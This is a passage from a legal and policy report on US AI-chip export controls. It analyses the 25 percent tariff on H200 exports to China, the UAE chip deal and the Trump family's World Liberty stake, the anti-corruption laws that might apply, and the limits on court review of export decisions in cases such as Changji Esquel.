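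Defenders can cite *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG* (1976), in which the Supreme Court held that Section 232 allows the President to charge license fees on imports, in that case oil. In February 2026, when the Court ruled that IEEPA does not authorize duties, it again mentioned that Section 232 does. Defenders can add that the tariff might reach some chips for domestic use, and that a company could avoid it by making its export chips in the United States. Trump also presented the tariff as the first phase of a plan that may lead to much broader chip tariffs, with relief for companies that invest in American production. Courts have traditionally deferred to Presidents on Section 232, but that deference may have weakened since *Loper Bright* (2024), in which the Supreme Court told judges to interpret statutes for themselves.

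*Algonquin* settles less than it might seem to. The government had identified dependence on foreign oil as the threat, and the fees were meant to reduce imports by making them more expensive. By contrast, the President is taxing H200 imports that an agency requires. The possibility of American production is a better reply, but it would be more convincing if the tariff applied to the much larger number of chips that American data centers import.

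### ECRA's ban on license fees

ECRA bans fees "in connection with" the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The dispute is about how far "in connection with" extends. Critics read it as covering a fee that the government collects under another law, if the fee is tied to an export license. They can cite the two January measures, which appeared a day apart and together did what Trump had promised in December.

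The government can answer that an importer owes the tariff when the chips arrive, whatever BIS decides about the license. It can also argue that the phrase "submission, processing, or consideration" describes the handling of an application, so Congress may only have meant to stop BIS from charging for paperwork. The tariff and the licenses don't cover exactly the same chips, since a licensed chip made in the United States would be exempt from the tariff and some unlicensed imports might owe it.

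Nvidia's filing for the quarter that ended on July 26 supports the critics' argument. Nvidia (2026) wrote that its licenses require an inspection in the United States and that "as a result" any H200 it ships under the program is subject to the tariff. If so, a company can't use the license without paying. No court appears to have interpreted the fee ban, so a court could accept either reading.

The 15 percent H20 arrangement was harder to defend because the government could not cite a tariff or regulation as the basis for its share of the revenue from sales it had licensed.

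### The Export Clause

The constitutional objection matters most in the long run, because Congress could remove the other two by amending a statute. The Export Clause provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State", and the Supreme Court has enforced it strictly.

In *Fairbank v. United States* (1901), the Court struck down a stamp tax on export bills of lading, the documents that carriers issue for a cargo. Because every shipment needed a bill of lading, the Court treated the tax as a burden on exporting, even though it did not fall on the goods themselves. The Court applied similar reasoning to taxes on marine insurance for exports in *Thames & Mersey Marine Insurance Co. v. United States* (1915) and *United States v. International Business Machines Corp.* (1996). These cases favor a challenger, since a licensed H200 must go through an American inspection,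 just as a cargo of wheat needed a bill of lading.

Other decisions favor the government. In *Turpin v. Burgess* (1886), the Court said that the clause allows a general tax on all property alike, as long as the government does not impose it on goods because they are going abroad or while they are on their way. In *Peck & Co. v. Lowe* (1918), it allowed an ordinary income tax on a company that mainly exported goods. The government could argue that the chip tariff is likewise not a tax on exporting. The tariff is due when the chips arrive in the United States, and it depends on their type and their use in the country, not on a sale to China.

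That argument would be stronger if the exemptions were narrower. The tariff resembles the general taxes in *Turpin* and *Peck* only if it also falls on chips that stay in the country, and so many domestic uses are exempt that it may apply to few of those chips. For H200s that enter the United States only for testing, the tariff looks much like a tax on goods headed to a foreign buyer.

The government can charge exporters a true user fee, which pays for a service. But in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected a harbor charge on exports because it was a percentage of the cargo's value and did not reflect how much an exporter used the harbor. The chip tariff is also a percentage of value, set at 25 percent. An independent laboratory tests the chips, and the administration does not appear to have claimed that the tariff pays for any service.

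On balance, the challengers have the stronger argument, mainly because the BIS rule and the exemptions together mean that the tariff applies to almost nothing except exports to China. A court that considered the tariff without the export rule could still uphold it.

### Who could sue

A legally doubtful arrangement can last for years if nobody is both able and willing to challenge it. A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means an injury that the defendant caused and that a court order could remedy.

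Nvidia has an injury because it pays the tariff, but it also profits from the sales. If the 1,000 chips in the example above earn Nvidia's companywide gross margin of 75 percent, they cost $7.5 million to make and sell for $30 million, which leaves a profit of $15 million after the $7.5 million tariff. Nvidia would gain $7.5 million on the next such shipment if it won in court and kept its licenses, but it would lose the $15 million profit if the government responded by refusing them. On these numbers, a lawsuit makes sense only if Nvidia puts the chance of a refusal below one in three, and BIS has wide discretion to refuse. AMD would face much the same choice.

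Others are less likely to have standing. Nvidia reported that it could not pass any of the tariff on to its customers, so a Chinese buyer would struggle to show a loss. American data centers are exempt from the tariff. Federal courts usually turn away taxpayers who object to how the government raises or spends money, and members of Congress who object to a President's breach of a statute. A competitor or customer might claim harm from the exports themselves, but it would be challenging the license, not the tariff, and would face ECRA's limits on judicial review.

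The importers who defeated the IEEPA tariffs had no such difficulty. They paid the duties and got nothing in return.

In January 2026 two Nvidia shareholders filed a case over the chip arrangement in a Delaware state court, though not against the government. They argued that ECRA forbids payments tied to an export license. They asked for company records, which shareholders often seek before deciding whether to sue directors, but did not ask the court to cancel the arrangement. The Congressional Research Service described no other lawsuit in its March analysis. It concluded that without a suitable plaintiff, Congress's response may decide in practice whether the President has this power.

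Nvidia might later decide to sue for its money back. Importers generally have two years to bring a case of this kind in the Court of International Trade, which hears tariff disputes, and a company that has given up on the Chinese market has fewer licenses to lose. But Nvidia still has a reason to stay on good terms with BIS, because it needs the agency's approval for exports to many other places, including several countries in Southeast Asia since November 2026.

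### What Nvidia shipped and the government collected

Sales started slowly. Nvidia received a license for a small number of H200s in February 2026, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that there had been "minimal exports", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

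The main obstacle was the Chinese government, which restricted purchases. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its fiscal year for H200s and supplier commitments it no longer needed. In the quarter ended July 26, its shipments to China made up less than 1 percent of its $89 billion in data center revenue, or less than $890 million.

China let in the first deliveries of H200 chips to ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licenses allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. The United States approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, by August or soon afterwards.

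Sales rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25. On November 17, 2026, Kress, who had become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned, told investors that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast. Its new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace", as quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

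The government has not published the total collected from the tariff. If all $2.4 billion came from H200s that entered the country that quarter, and their customs value equaled their price, the tariff on them would have been $600 million. The actual amount could be much lower.

The number of chips is also uncertain. AsiaOne carried a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. At $30,000 each, those chips would be worth $18 billion, but that quarter's reported sales of $2.4 billion would cover only 80,000. Either the estimate is too high or most of the stored chips were not included in those sales.

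### The case for selling and the case against

The administration defended the H200 sales as a way to keep customers on American technology, much as Lutnick had defended the H20 sales. Kessler said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Trump also promised benefits for jobs, manufacturing and taxpayers, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Huang, who had lobbied for the change for months, told an interviewer in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

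The sales also had limits. The H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's best chips when Trump announced the deal, and the supply rules gave American customers priority. The tariff reinforces that priority because Nvidia has to absorb it on sales to China, so it earns more from an American buyer at the same price.

Critics wanted to keep Chinese AI developers short of computing power and preserve the American lead. Older chips are still useful to a developer who can buy enough of them, and the volume cap would have allowed a great many. AsiaOne reported that several large Chinese internet companies have each obtained about 10,000 H200s. In about nine months, 10,000 H200s running at 40 percent of their top speed could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the amount of training computation at which the Diffusion Rule would have started to control a model's weights.

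A 25 percent tariff doesn't make a chip any less useful to a foreign military, so it can't make a dangerous sale safe. If a sale is already safe, ECRA's fee ban suggests that the license should be free. The money goes to the Treasury, so the tariff is not self-serving in this report's sense, but it does give the government a financial reason to approve sales that it is supposed to judge on security grounds. Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Revenue may not have been the reason, since the President had already announced that he wanted the sales to happen.

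Beijing's response weakened the administration's argument. By January 2026, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had acknowledged that China was "rejecting" the H200, as *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted on the day BIS announced the rule. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Technopolis News that China would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware. If he is right, allowing H200 sales was unlikely to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology for long, although it did give some of them thousands of good chips.

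## The chip agreement with the United Arab Emirates and the President's business interests

The tariff on chips for China goes to the Treasury, but investors close to the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) agreed to pay $500 million for almost half of a company founded by President Trump and his sons. The UAE later obtained American AI chips that the Biden administration had been reluctant to let it buy. Nobody has proved that the UAE got the chips in exchange for the investment, but the case raises the question of what could legally be done if a President sold an export license for private gain.

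The central figure on the Emirati side is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president. Tahnoon chairs both G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and MGX, a state-backed investment firm. The American company is World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency business started in 2024. Its founders include Steve Witkoff, Trump's special envoy to the Middle East, and two of Witkoff's sons.

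### The chips

The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation in May 2025, during Trump's Gulf tour. A preliminary version would have let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, including 100,000 for G42, according to *American National Security FOR SALE*, a June 2026 staff report by Senate Banking Democrats. Most of the rest would have gone to American companies' data centers in the UAE. The Diffusion Rule, which Commerce abandoned the week of Trump's tour, had set a standard quota equal to about 50,000 H100s over three years.

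The licenses took longer. Middle East Eye, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American officials were holding up the sales because they feared China could gain access to the technology. On November 19, 2025, Commerce approved the sale of 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips to G42 and the same number to Humain, a Saudi company.

BIS went much further on July 10, 2026, with a rule that took effect immediately and without public comment. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) lets UAE government agencies receive AI chips without a license. It does the same for G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft and OpenAI. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS acts, and the two firms must reapply if they have not become American companies by then. BIS also wrote that it "intends to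 favorably review" license applications involving MGX.

Other companies can ask to join the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. The rule gives no role in these decisions to the Departments of Defense and Energy, which take part in ordinary license reviews.

### The money

On January 16, 2025, four days before Trump's inauguration, Tahnoon's representatives signed a contract with Eric Trump, the President's son, to buy 49 percent of World Liberty. The public learned of the sale a year later from a Wall Street Journal investigation. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump's Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) says that $187 million of the initial $250 million payment went to Trump family entities, and at least $31 million was due to go to entities linked to Witkoff's family.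 World Liberty confirmed the sale to Fortune, according to Weiss's *How a 'spy sheikh' bought 49% of the Trump family's flagship crypto* (2026).

Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 came out in June 2026. In a letter on the website of the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren put Trump's own income from the sale at $263 million, out of about $1.4 billion he made from cryptocurrency in 2025.

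The $263 million fits the reported terms if the buyers paid the full $500 million in 2025. Trump entities received about 75 percent of the first payment, and the same share of the full price would be $375 million. Other family members own 30 percent of the family's holding company. If the President owns the remaining 70 percent, his share would be about $262 million. If the buyers did pay in full in 2025, the second payment almost certainly came after he took office, which matters for the constitutional ban on foreign payments.

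A second deal involved World Liberty's stablecoin, USD1, a digital token that holders can exchange for one dollar. The issuer earns interest on the money it holds in reserve. In May 2025 World Liberty announced that MGX would use USD1 to make a $2 billion investment in Binance, a large cryptocurrency exchange. The deal increased the value of USD1 in circulation from $127 million to more than $2.1 billion. The Senate staff report cites a Bloomberg estimate that a 4 percent return on the reserves would bring in $80 million a year, including about $30 million for the Trump family.

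G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel, Martin Edelman, also joined World Liberty's board after the investment, and another G42 executive became an adviser. In August 2026, The Block's *UAE ‘spy sheikh’ takes 49% stake in Trump family’s bank venture* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal finding that Tahnoon and his co-investors also held 49 percent of the company through which World Liberty was seeking a bank charter. A federal regulator had given the bank preliminary approval a few weeks earlier.

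### Was there an exchange?

The timing, the sums and the overlapping people are well documented. Tahnoon also visited the White House on March 18, 2025 (Adamson, 2025, *The UAE's Trump-Era AI Strategy*), two months after the World Liberty contract and two months before the chip agreement. Critics allege that Trump gave the UAE chips because of the money. Warren called the deal "corruption, plain and simple", according to ABC News. The Senate staff report more cautiously describes a "possibility" of pay-to-play.

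The staff report lists ten policy actions that helped the UAE, but the number of actions is weak evidence. One of them, ending the Diffusion Rule, also helped many other countries.

World Liberty told Fortune that any claim of a connection to the chip decisions was "100% false". White House spokesperson Anna Kelly said that the President's assets were in a trust managed by his children and that there were no conflicts of interest. Trump told reporters, "I don't know about it," and said his sons were handling the business, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026) reported that the company and the White House were still denying any conflict in late November.

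The trust doesn't resolve the objection, because Trump still receives the income. His statement that he did not know about the investment is more important, because if it is true, he did not personally trade chips for the investment in May or November 2025. That defense doesn't work for the July 2026 rule, because the sale had been in the news for five months by then.

Other facts make a simple exchange less likely. The UAE waited six months for its first large approval, and Humain got the same number of chips although no Saudi investor is known to have bought a comparable stake in World Liberty. The July rule also has a more immediate explanation. According to The Jerusalem Post, again citing the Wall Street Journal, Emirati officials went directly to the White House for chip access after the American military campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, began.

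On the other side, the parties did not disclose the sale for a year, and BIS promised favorable treatment to MGX by name. Citing three former officials and two other people, Politico's *Staff warned of major security risks from giving UAE new tech access* reported that the administration ignored warnings from career Commerce staff. The President's family clearly profited from Emirati investors, but the public evidence does not establish that this profit was the purpose of the chip decisions. The decisions therefore do not meet this report's test for a self-serving use of power, though they come close enough to justify an investigation.

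### The policy case for the agreement

In 2025, the administration mainly argued that the agreement would spread American AI technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it a "major milestone" toward American dominance in AI, and the White House said the UAE had promised strict measures against diversion, according to The Cipher Brief. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) added that the UAE had supported the operation against Iran and would match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. President Biden had also named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in 2024.

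The Gulf has practical advantages for data centers, above all cheap energy and governments willing to pay. The Iran war weakened the case for building there. Just Security reported that Iranian missiles had hit Amazon data centers in Bahrain.

The more serious objection is that chips or computing power could reach China. G42 used to work closely with the Chinese company Huawei, and the Financial Times reported in October 2025 that American intelligence had found G42 supplying technology that China used to improve its missiles. G42 had promised to sell its Chinese holdings, but press reports suggested that it had moved them to another Emirati investment firm. In an August 2026 letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), Warren pointed out that the UAE was the only country in its new export category that belonged to none of the four international groups coordinating export controls. The law firm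 Squire Patton Boggs also wrote that the designation "sits oddly" with the UAE's absence from these groups.

An official with no stake in World Liberty could reasonably have approved at least some of these sales. That makes a corrupt motive especially hard to prove, since the government can give a plausible public reason for each decision.

### Which laws forbid selling a license for private gain?

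ECRA lists policy goals for Commerce to consider, but it sets no test of motive and does not require Commerce to check whether the President or an official has a financial tie to the buyer. Any penalty for a corruptly granted license would have to come from another law.

The criminal conflict-of-interest statute forbids executive branch officials to take part in matters that affect their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child, but it does not apply to the President. Congress wrote that exemption into law in 1989. The Justice Department had concluded in 1974 that the statute did not cover the President, reasoning that a President who had to step aside might be unable to carry out constitutional duties. A Commerce official with a conflict can leave a license decision to a colleague, but anyone who made the decision in the President's place would still work for the President.

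The statute does cover Lutnick and Witkoff. However, a prosecutor would have to show that the chip decision had a direct and predictable effect on the official's finances, which don't include the holdings of adult children. A license for G42 makes G42 more valuable, but it does not obviously change the value of World Liberty, even though Tahnoon has a stake in both.

Bribery law comes closer. An official commits bribery by corruptly accepting something of value, personally or for someone else, in return for being influenced in an official act. Money for a family company can count as something of value. Granting a license is an official act even under *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), in which the Supreme Court narrowed the term and held that merely arranging a meeting does not count. But the exchange is hard to prove. Prosecutors can rely on circumstantial evidence, but a payment followed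 by a favorable decision is rarely enough. Trump was also still President-elect when World Liberty signed the contract. The statute explicitly covers members of Congress who have not yet taken office, but whether it covers an incoming President is less clear.

*Trump v. United States* (2024) also makes prosecution harder. The Supreme Court gave former Presidents absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, such as the pardon power. They have at least presumptive immunity for other official acts and none for unofficial ones. The power to license chip exports comes from Congress, so presumptive immunity probably covers its use, and prosecutors can try to overcome that immunity. They could also argue that accepting money for a family business is an unofficial act.

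The Court's limits on evidence may matter more than the immunity. In a bribery case, prosecutors can use the public record to show that the President performed the official act, and they can prove what the President demanded or accepted in return. But they cannot use testimony or private records from the President or White House advisers to examine the act itself. In a case about the UAE agreement, a jury could see the World Liberty contract and the published chip rule, but perhaps not the internal discussions that could connect them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who agreed with much of the ruling, did not join this part because she thought it would hamper bribery prosecutions.

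The Justice Department does not prosecute sitting Presidents. Trump's term ends in January 2029, and the usual five-year limit for charging federal crimes would then leave prosecutors about 16 months to charge any bribery from May 2025. Aides can be prosecuted during his term, but the President can pardon them.

The Constitution's Foreign Emoluments Clause forbids federal officeholders to accept a "present" or "Emolument" from a foreign state without the consent of Congress, and a violation would not require proof of an exchange. In *Donald Trump's violations of the Constitution's Emoluments Clauses*, CREW, a watchdog group that took part in the emoluments lawsuits of Trump's first term, interprets the ban to include profits and other advantages. The Justice Department argued during that term that the clause covers payment for an official's services but not ordinary business income. A court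 would also have to decide whether money from Tahnoon's investment company came from the UAE itself, and whether any of it arrived after the inauguration. The Domestic Emoluments Clause is less relevant because it concerns payments from the federal government and the states.

The first-term lawsuits never produced a final answer. They began in 2017, and the courts spent most of the next four years considering whether the plaintiffs had standing. Appeals courts let two cases continue, one brought by competitors of Trump's hotels and restaurants and the other by Maryland and the District of Columbia. A third appeals court dismissed a suit by members of Congress, ruling that individual members could not sue on behalf of Congress as a whole. In January 2021, after Trump left office, the Supreme Court ordered the two surviving cases dismissed as moot.

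In October 2026 a shareholder in Circle, which issues a stablecoin that competes with World Liberty's, sued over more than $2 billion in deals linked to the UAE. World Liberty replied that it follows all American laws (Henderson, 2026, *Trump Crypto Lawsuit Targets $2B in UAE Deals*). The plaintiff may have trouble explaining why a shareholder should sue when Circle has not. If the suit lasts as long as the earlier ones, Trump will be out of office before it ends, although a valid claim for money could continue after he leaves.

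### What Congress has asked for

Democrats have made many requests but have publicly received little in response. In February 2026, Warren and three colleagues sought a Senate vote on a resolution condemning the chip sales and calling for their reversal, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Van Hollen, Kim, and Slotkin Push for Vote on Senate Floor* (2026). In June, the senior Democrats on five Senate panels asked the Republican chairs to hold hearings, in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee (2026). After Trump's disclosure for 2025 came out, Warren (2026) asked him for an updated one by July 23.

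Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave the most direct answer so far when he told a House committee in July that he had not discussed export restrictions on the UAE with World Liberty or the President's family. He did not say whether Lutnick had. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Kamlager-Dove (2026) asked Lutnick whether he had discussed them, whether the White House had requested the UAE's new status, and whether State, Defense and Energy had agreed to it. The deadline was September 2, and no public reply appears to have followed.

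Democrats will be able to issue subpoenas when they take over the committees in January 2027. World Liberty can't invoke executive privilege to protect its own contracts and emails. But in *Trump v. Mazars* (2020), the Supreme Court told judges to examine congressional demands for a President's personal financial records more closely than ordinary subpoenas, so a dispute could take months or years.

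Bills to bar such conflicts have focused on cryptocurrency. The End Crypto Corruption Act, which Senator Jeff Merkley introduced in May 2025, would forbid Presidents, other senior officials and their immediate families to profit from issuing or promoting crypto assets. In July 2026 Warren asked Senate leaders to put a similar ban into a larger bill on cryptocurrency markets. The chip bills listed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls on AI Chips* (2026) deal with smuggling and priority for American buyers. Warren did not present any of them as a conflict-of-interest measure.

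A ban limited to cryptocurrency would leave a foreign government free to invest in a President's hotels or other businesses. Congress could instead make every applicant for a chip license disclose its owners' payments to companies in which the President or close relatives have a stake. A disclosure rule would not force a President to withdraw from any decision, so it would avoid the main objection to extending the conflict-of-interest statute. The rule would have to cover exemptions as well as licenses, because G42 no longer needs a license.

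## Challenging an export-control decision in court: the Esquel case

Congress has exempted export controls from most of the rules under which federal courts review agencies. A company that loses an export license or is put on the Entity List can still sue, but it usually has to prove that officials violated a clear command in a statute or the Constitution. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, sued in 2021, arguing that its listing violated a clear statutory command, but failed to get a court order removing it from the list. The appeals court did not consider whether the government's accusation against the company was true.

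### How courts normally review an agency

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) of 1946 normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule, take public comments and explain the version it adopts. It also lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a federal court to set the decision aside as "arbitrary" or "capricious". The Supreme Court said in a 1983 case about car safety that an agency acts arbitrarily if it relies on a factor that Congress did not want it to consider, ignores an important part of the problem, or gives an explanation that contradicts its own evidence.

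Judges may not replace the agency's policy with their own. But the government can defend the decision only with the reasons it had at the time. An agency that reverses itself must also acknowledge the change and give good reasons for the new policy.

This kind of review can help a company even in national security cases. In June 2026 the Pentagon added WuXi AppTec, a Chinese company that develops and makes drugs for other firms, to a list of "Chinese military companies". Congress created that list in a defense law, so the APA applies. The Pentagon published a one-sentence justification, but in court it had to produce an internal report that gave three grounds for the listing. According to the report, a state-owned aviation company held 5.32 percent of WuXi through a fund, WuXi had done research with universities supervised by a Chinese defense agency, and a WuXi subsidiary had done one study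 with a military hospital.

In *WuXi AppTec Co., Ltd. v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia accepted that review in this field is "extremely deferential" but found that the Pentagon's justifications departed from its own record. Only eight weeks after WuXi sued, he blocked the designation while the case continues.

### What ECRA takes away

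Section 4821 of Title 50, part of ECRA, exempts "the functions exercised under this subchapter" from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, formal hearings and judicial review. The only exceptions concern penalties.

Losing public comment probably matters least, because the APA has its own foreign affairs exemption, which BIS could often have used, and license decisions for individual companies never required public comment. But according to the U.S. Code, under the export law that preceded ECRA, Congress intended the public to have a meaningful chance to comment even on controls that took effect immediately. Commerce was then supposed to consider the comments and reissue the rule in final form.

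The loss of the other two protections matters more. Officials don't have to give a court a reasoned explanation for an export decision, and a judge can't strike down the decision merely because it is arbitrary. If the APA had applied, for example, someone harmed by the July 2025 reversal on Nvidia's H20 could have asked a court whether the government had addressed its earlier concern about Chinese supercomputers.

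The President must notify two congressional committees before any change to the export regulations and explain its "intent and rationale", but the committees can't block the change. This requirement covers only amendments to the regulations, so it probably doesn't apply to an "is informed" letter to a single company.

Companies can still request documents under the Freedom of Information Act, which section 4821 leaves in place. WorldECR's *US court rejects BIS bid to withhold Entity List documents* (2025) describes an October 2025 ruling involving Yangtze Memory Technologies, a Chinese chip maker that BIS had put on the Entity List in December 2022. The company's lawyers requested its file in September 2023. BIS found 553 pages but released only 141, most of them in part. The judge ruled that BIS had not justified withholding the rest. He read ECRA's secrecy provision narrowly, citing the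 law's policy of transparency. But he did not order BIS to release anything, so two years after its request the company still did not have the full file.

### Why Changji Esquel lost

Changji Esquel runs a spinning mill in Xinjiang, a region of China where, according to the US government, the authorities have imprisoned Uyghurs and other minorities and subjected them to forced labor. Commerce put the company on the Entity List in July 2020, accusing it of using such labor. The company denied the accusation and asked to be taken off the list. It sued a year later, according to Midpage's case summary, *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2021).

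Esquel's main argument was that Congress had chosen the grounds for adding a company to the Entity List and had left out human rights. ECRA links the list to the policy statement on weapons proliferation, terrorism and similar threats, but human rights appear in a different statement.

Because the company could not use the APA, it turned to *ultra vires* review. The Latin phrase means "beyond the powers", and the claim dates from before the APA, when courts sometimes stopped officials who acted without any legal authority. Under the test used by the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a company must show all of the following:

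1. Congress has not expressly barred courts from reviewing the decision.
2. No other procedure exists for reviewing the claim.
3. The agency plainly exceeded its powers and violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is "clear and mandatory".

Changji Esquel failed on the third point. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), Judge Gregory Katsas explained that another part of ECRA lets Commerce take any action necessary to carry out the law, unless the action is "otherwise prohibited by law". Protecting human rights is one of ECRA's stated goals, so listing violators could help carry out the law. The Entity List provision requires Commerce to list parties on security grounds but does not forbid listings on other grounds. The company's lawyers conceded at the hearing that Commerce could probably create a separate list of human rights abusers.

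Esquel's lawyers also relied on familiar rules for reading statutes, such as the rule that when Congress names some grounds, it implicitly excludes others. The court answered that such rules can settle a close case but can't establish a clear prohibition where the statute is silent, especially in foreign affairs, where judges defer to the executive branch. Both houses of Congress had also passed versions of a bill to add serious human rights abuses to the grounds for listing, which the company took as a sign that Commerce did not already have the power. Katsas replied that even if Commerce did have it, the bill would settle the dispute and make such listings mandatory.

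The company's second claim was that Commerce had broken its own regulation, which requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing. The court doubted that breaking a regulation can ever count as acting ultra vires. It also refused to examine the facts or Commerce's explanation, since that would largely restore the review that Congress had removed. Changji Esquel therefore could not use the kind of argument that won WuXi its injunction.

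In *Out of Control*, Teter (2026) calls the decision a poor reading of ECRA and argues that a court should overturn it. Teter's reading is probably the more natural one, because it is hard to see why Congress tied the list to one of ECRA's goals if Commerce may list a company to serve any of them. But a challenger needs more than a more natural reading to win an ultra vires case.

Teter also suggests limiting the precedent to human rights, so that a company could still challenge a listing made for economic bargaining. The best example is BIS's rule on affiliates of listed companies, which the administration suspended in a trade deal with China. Such a challenge would be stronger than Changji Esquel's, because ECRA at least mentions human rights as a reason for export controls. But a court would have to question whether the government's stated security reason was the real one, and ultra vires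 review gives it little room to do so.

American companies face the same test. Eleven days before the Esquel decision, the D.C. Circuit (2022) ruled against FedEx, which had challenged Commerce's power to penalize it for unknowingly helping customers break export rules.

### The Supreme Court narrows the test

The Supreme Court described ultra vires review in similar terms in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Texas and a local business had challenged a federal license for a private site to store spent nuclear fuel, arguing that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had no power to license such sites. Six justices ruled that the plaintiffs could not sue because they had not been parties to the licensing proceeding. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that they had also relabeled an ordinary argument about the agency's authority as an ultra vires claim. Like Katsas, he compared such claims to a "Hail Mary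 pass", a desperate long throw in American football that rarely succeeds.

Exporters could have particular trouble with Kavanaugh's statement in the opinion that ultra vires review is unavailable if a statutory review scheme "forecloses all other forms of judicial review", because the government could argue that section 4821 does so. The best reply is that Congress excluded review under the APA but did not mention other lawsuits, which is why the D.C. Circuit considered Changji Esquel's claim. Farah (2025), in *Supreme Court narrows path to challenge NRC decisions*, reported that the ruling could also make presidential actions harder to challenge.

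### Does Loper Bright help exporters?

For 40 years, under the *Chevron* doctrine, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). Drawing partly on an older constitutional tradition that judges decide what the law means, the Court told judges to find the best reading themselves. An exporter could argue that the Esquel decision is now out of date, because the D.C. Circuit relied partly on *Chevron*-era cases when it gave little weight to the usual rules of interpretation.

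The government has the better argument. *Loper Bright* interpreted the APA's section on judicial review, which does not apply to most ECRA decisions. The D.C. Circuit had described ultra vires review as more favorable to the government than *Chevron*, so the end of *Chevron* does not by itself make an ultra vires claim easier to win. In *NRC v. Texas*, a year after *Loper Bright*, the justices still required such a claim to show a violation of a specific prohibition.

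### Penalty cases and the Constitution

*Loper Bright* may help more in a criminal case, where a judge has to decide what the law forbids before a jury can convict. Prosecutors must also prove a willful violation beyond a reasonable doubt. But a defendant may not be able to dispute the policy behind a control. In *United States v. Mandel* (1990), a case under the older export law, a federal appeals court refused to let defendants contest Commerce's decision to put a product on the control list.

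Companies have less protection against civil penalties under ECRA than they had under the older law. ECRA's penalty provision lets Commerce fine a company, revoke its licenses or ban it from exporting, but only after notice and a chance for a hearing within the agency. The older law, as printed in the U.S. Code (2000), also let a company appeal to a court, which would set aside findings that lacked substantial evidence. ECRA's penalty provision has no similar right of appeal.

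Teter writes that courts can review these penalties, but cites a provision on violations of the anti-boycott rules, which limit American companies' participation in foreign boycotts. A company fined for an ordinary export violation may therefore have to rely on an ultra vires or constitutional claim.

Courts can still hear constitutional claims because Congress did not clearly exclude them. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court allowed a dismissed CIA employee to bring such claims even though Congress had given the agency's director almost complete discretion over firing. An American exporter could bring claims under the First Amendment or the guarantees of due process and equal protection.

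Foreign buyers have much weaker claims. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. A Malaysian data center company would probably have no case if BIS cut off its chip supply because the company's owner had insulted the President.

Other constitutional arguments are less promising even for Americans. A company could argue that ECRA delegates too much power to the President, but the Supreme Court almost never strikes down a law for that reason. The company could also demand compensation if export rules destroyed its business, though Teter thinks such a claim is almost certainly premature.

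### A chip maker that criticizes the President

Suppose an American chip maker has licenses to sell to approved buyers in China and to a data center in Malaysia. The company's chief executive criticizes the President on television. Four days later, BIS revokes all the company's licenses, citing "national security" without giving details. A rival with similar chips and customers keeps its licenses.

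The table gives rough estimates of how the company's claims might fare.

| Claim | Would a court hear it? | Likely result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS acted arbitrarily or gave no proper reasons | No, because of section 4821 | Dismissal | A few months |
| ECRA did not authorize the revocation | Yes, under the ultra vires test | The company probably loses | About four months for a first ruling and a year with an appeal, as in the Esquel case |
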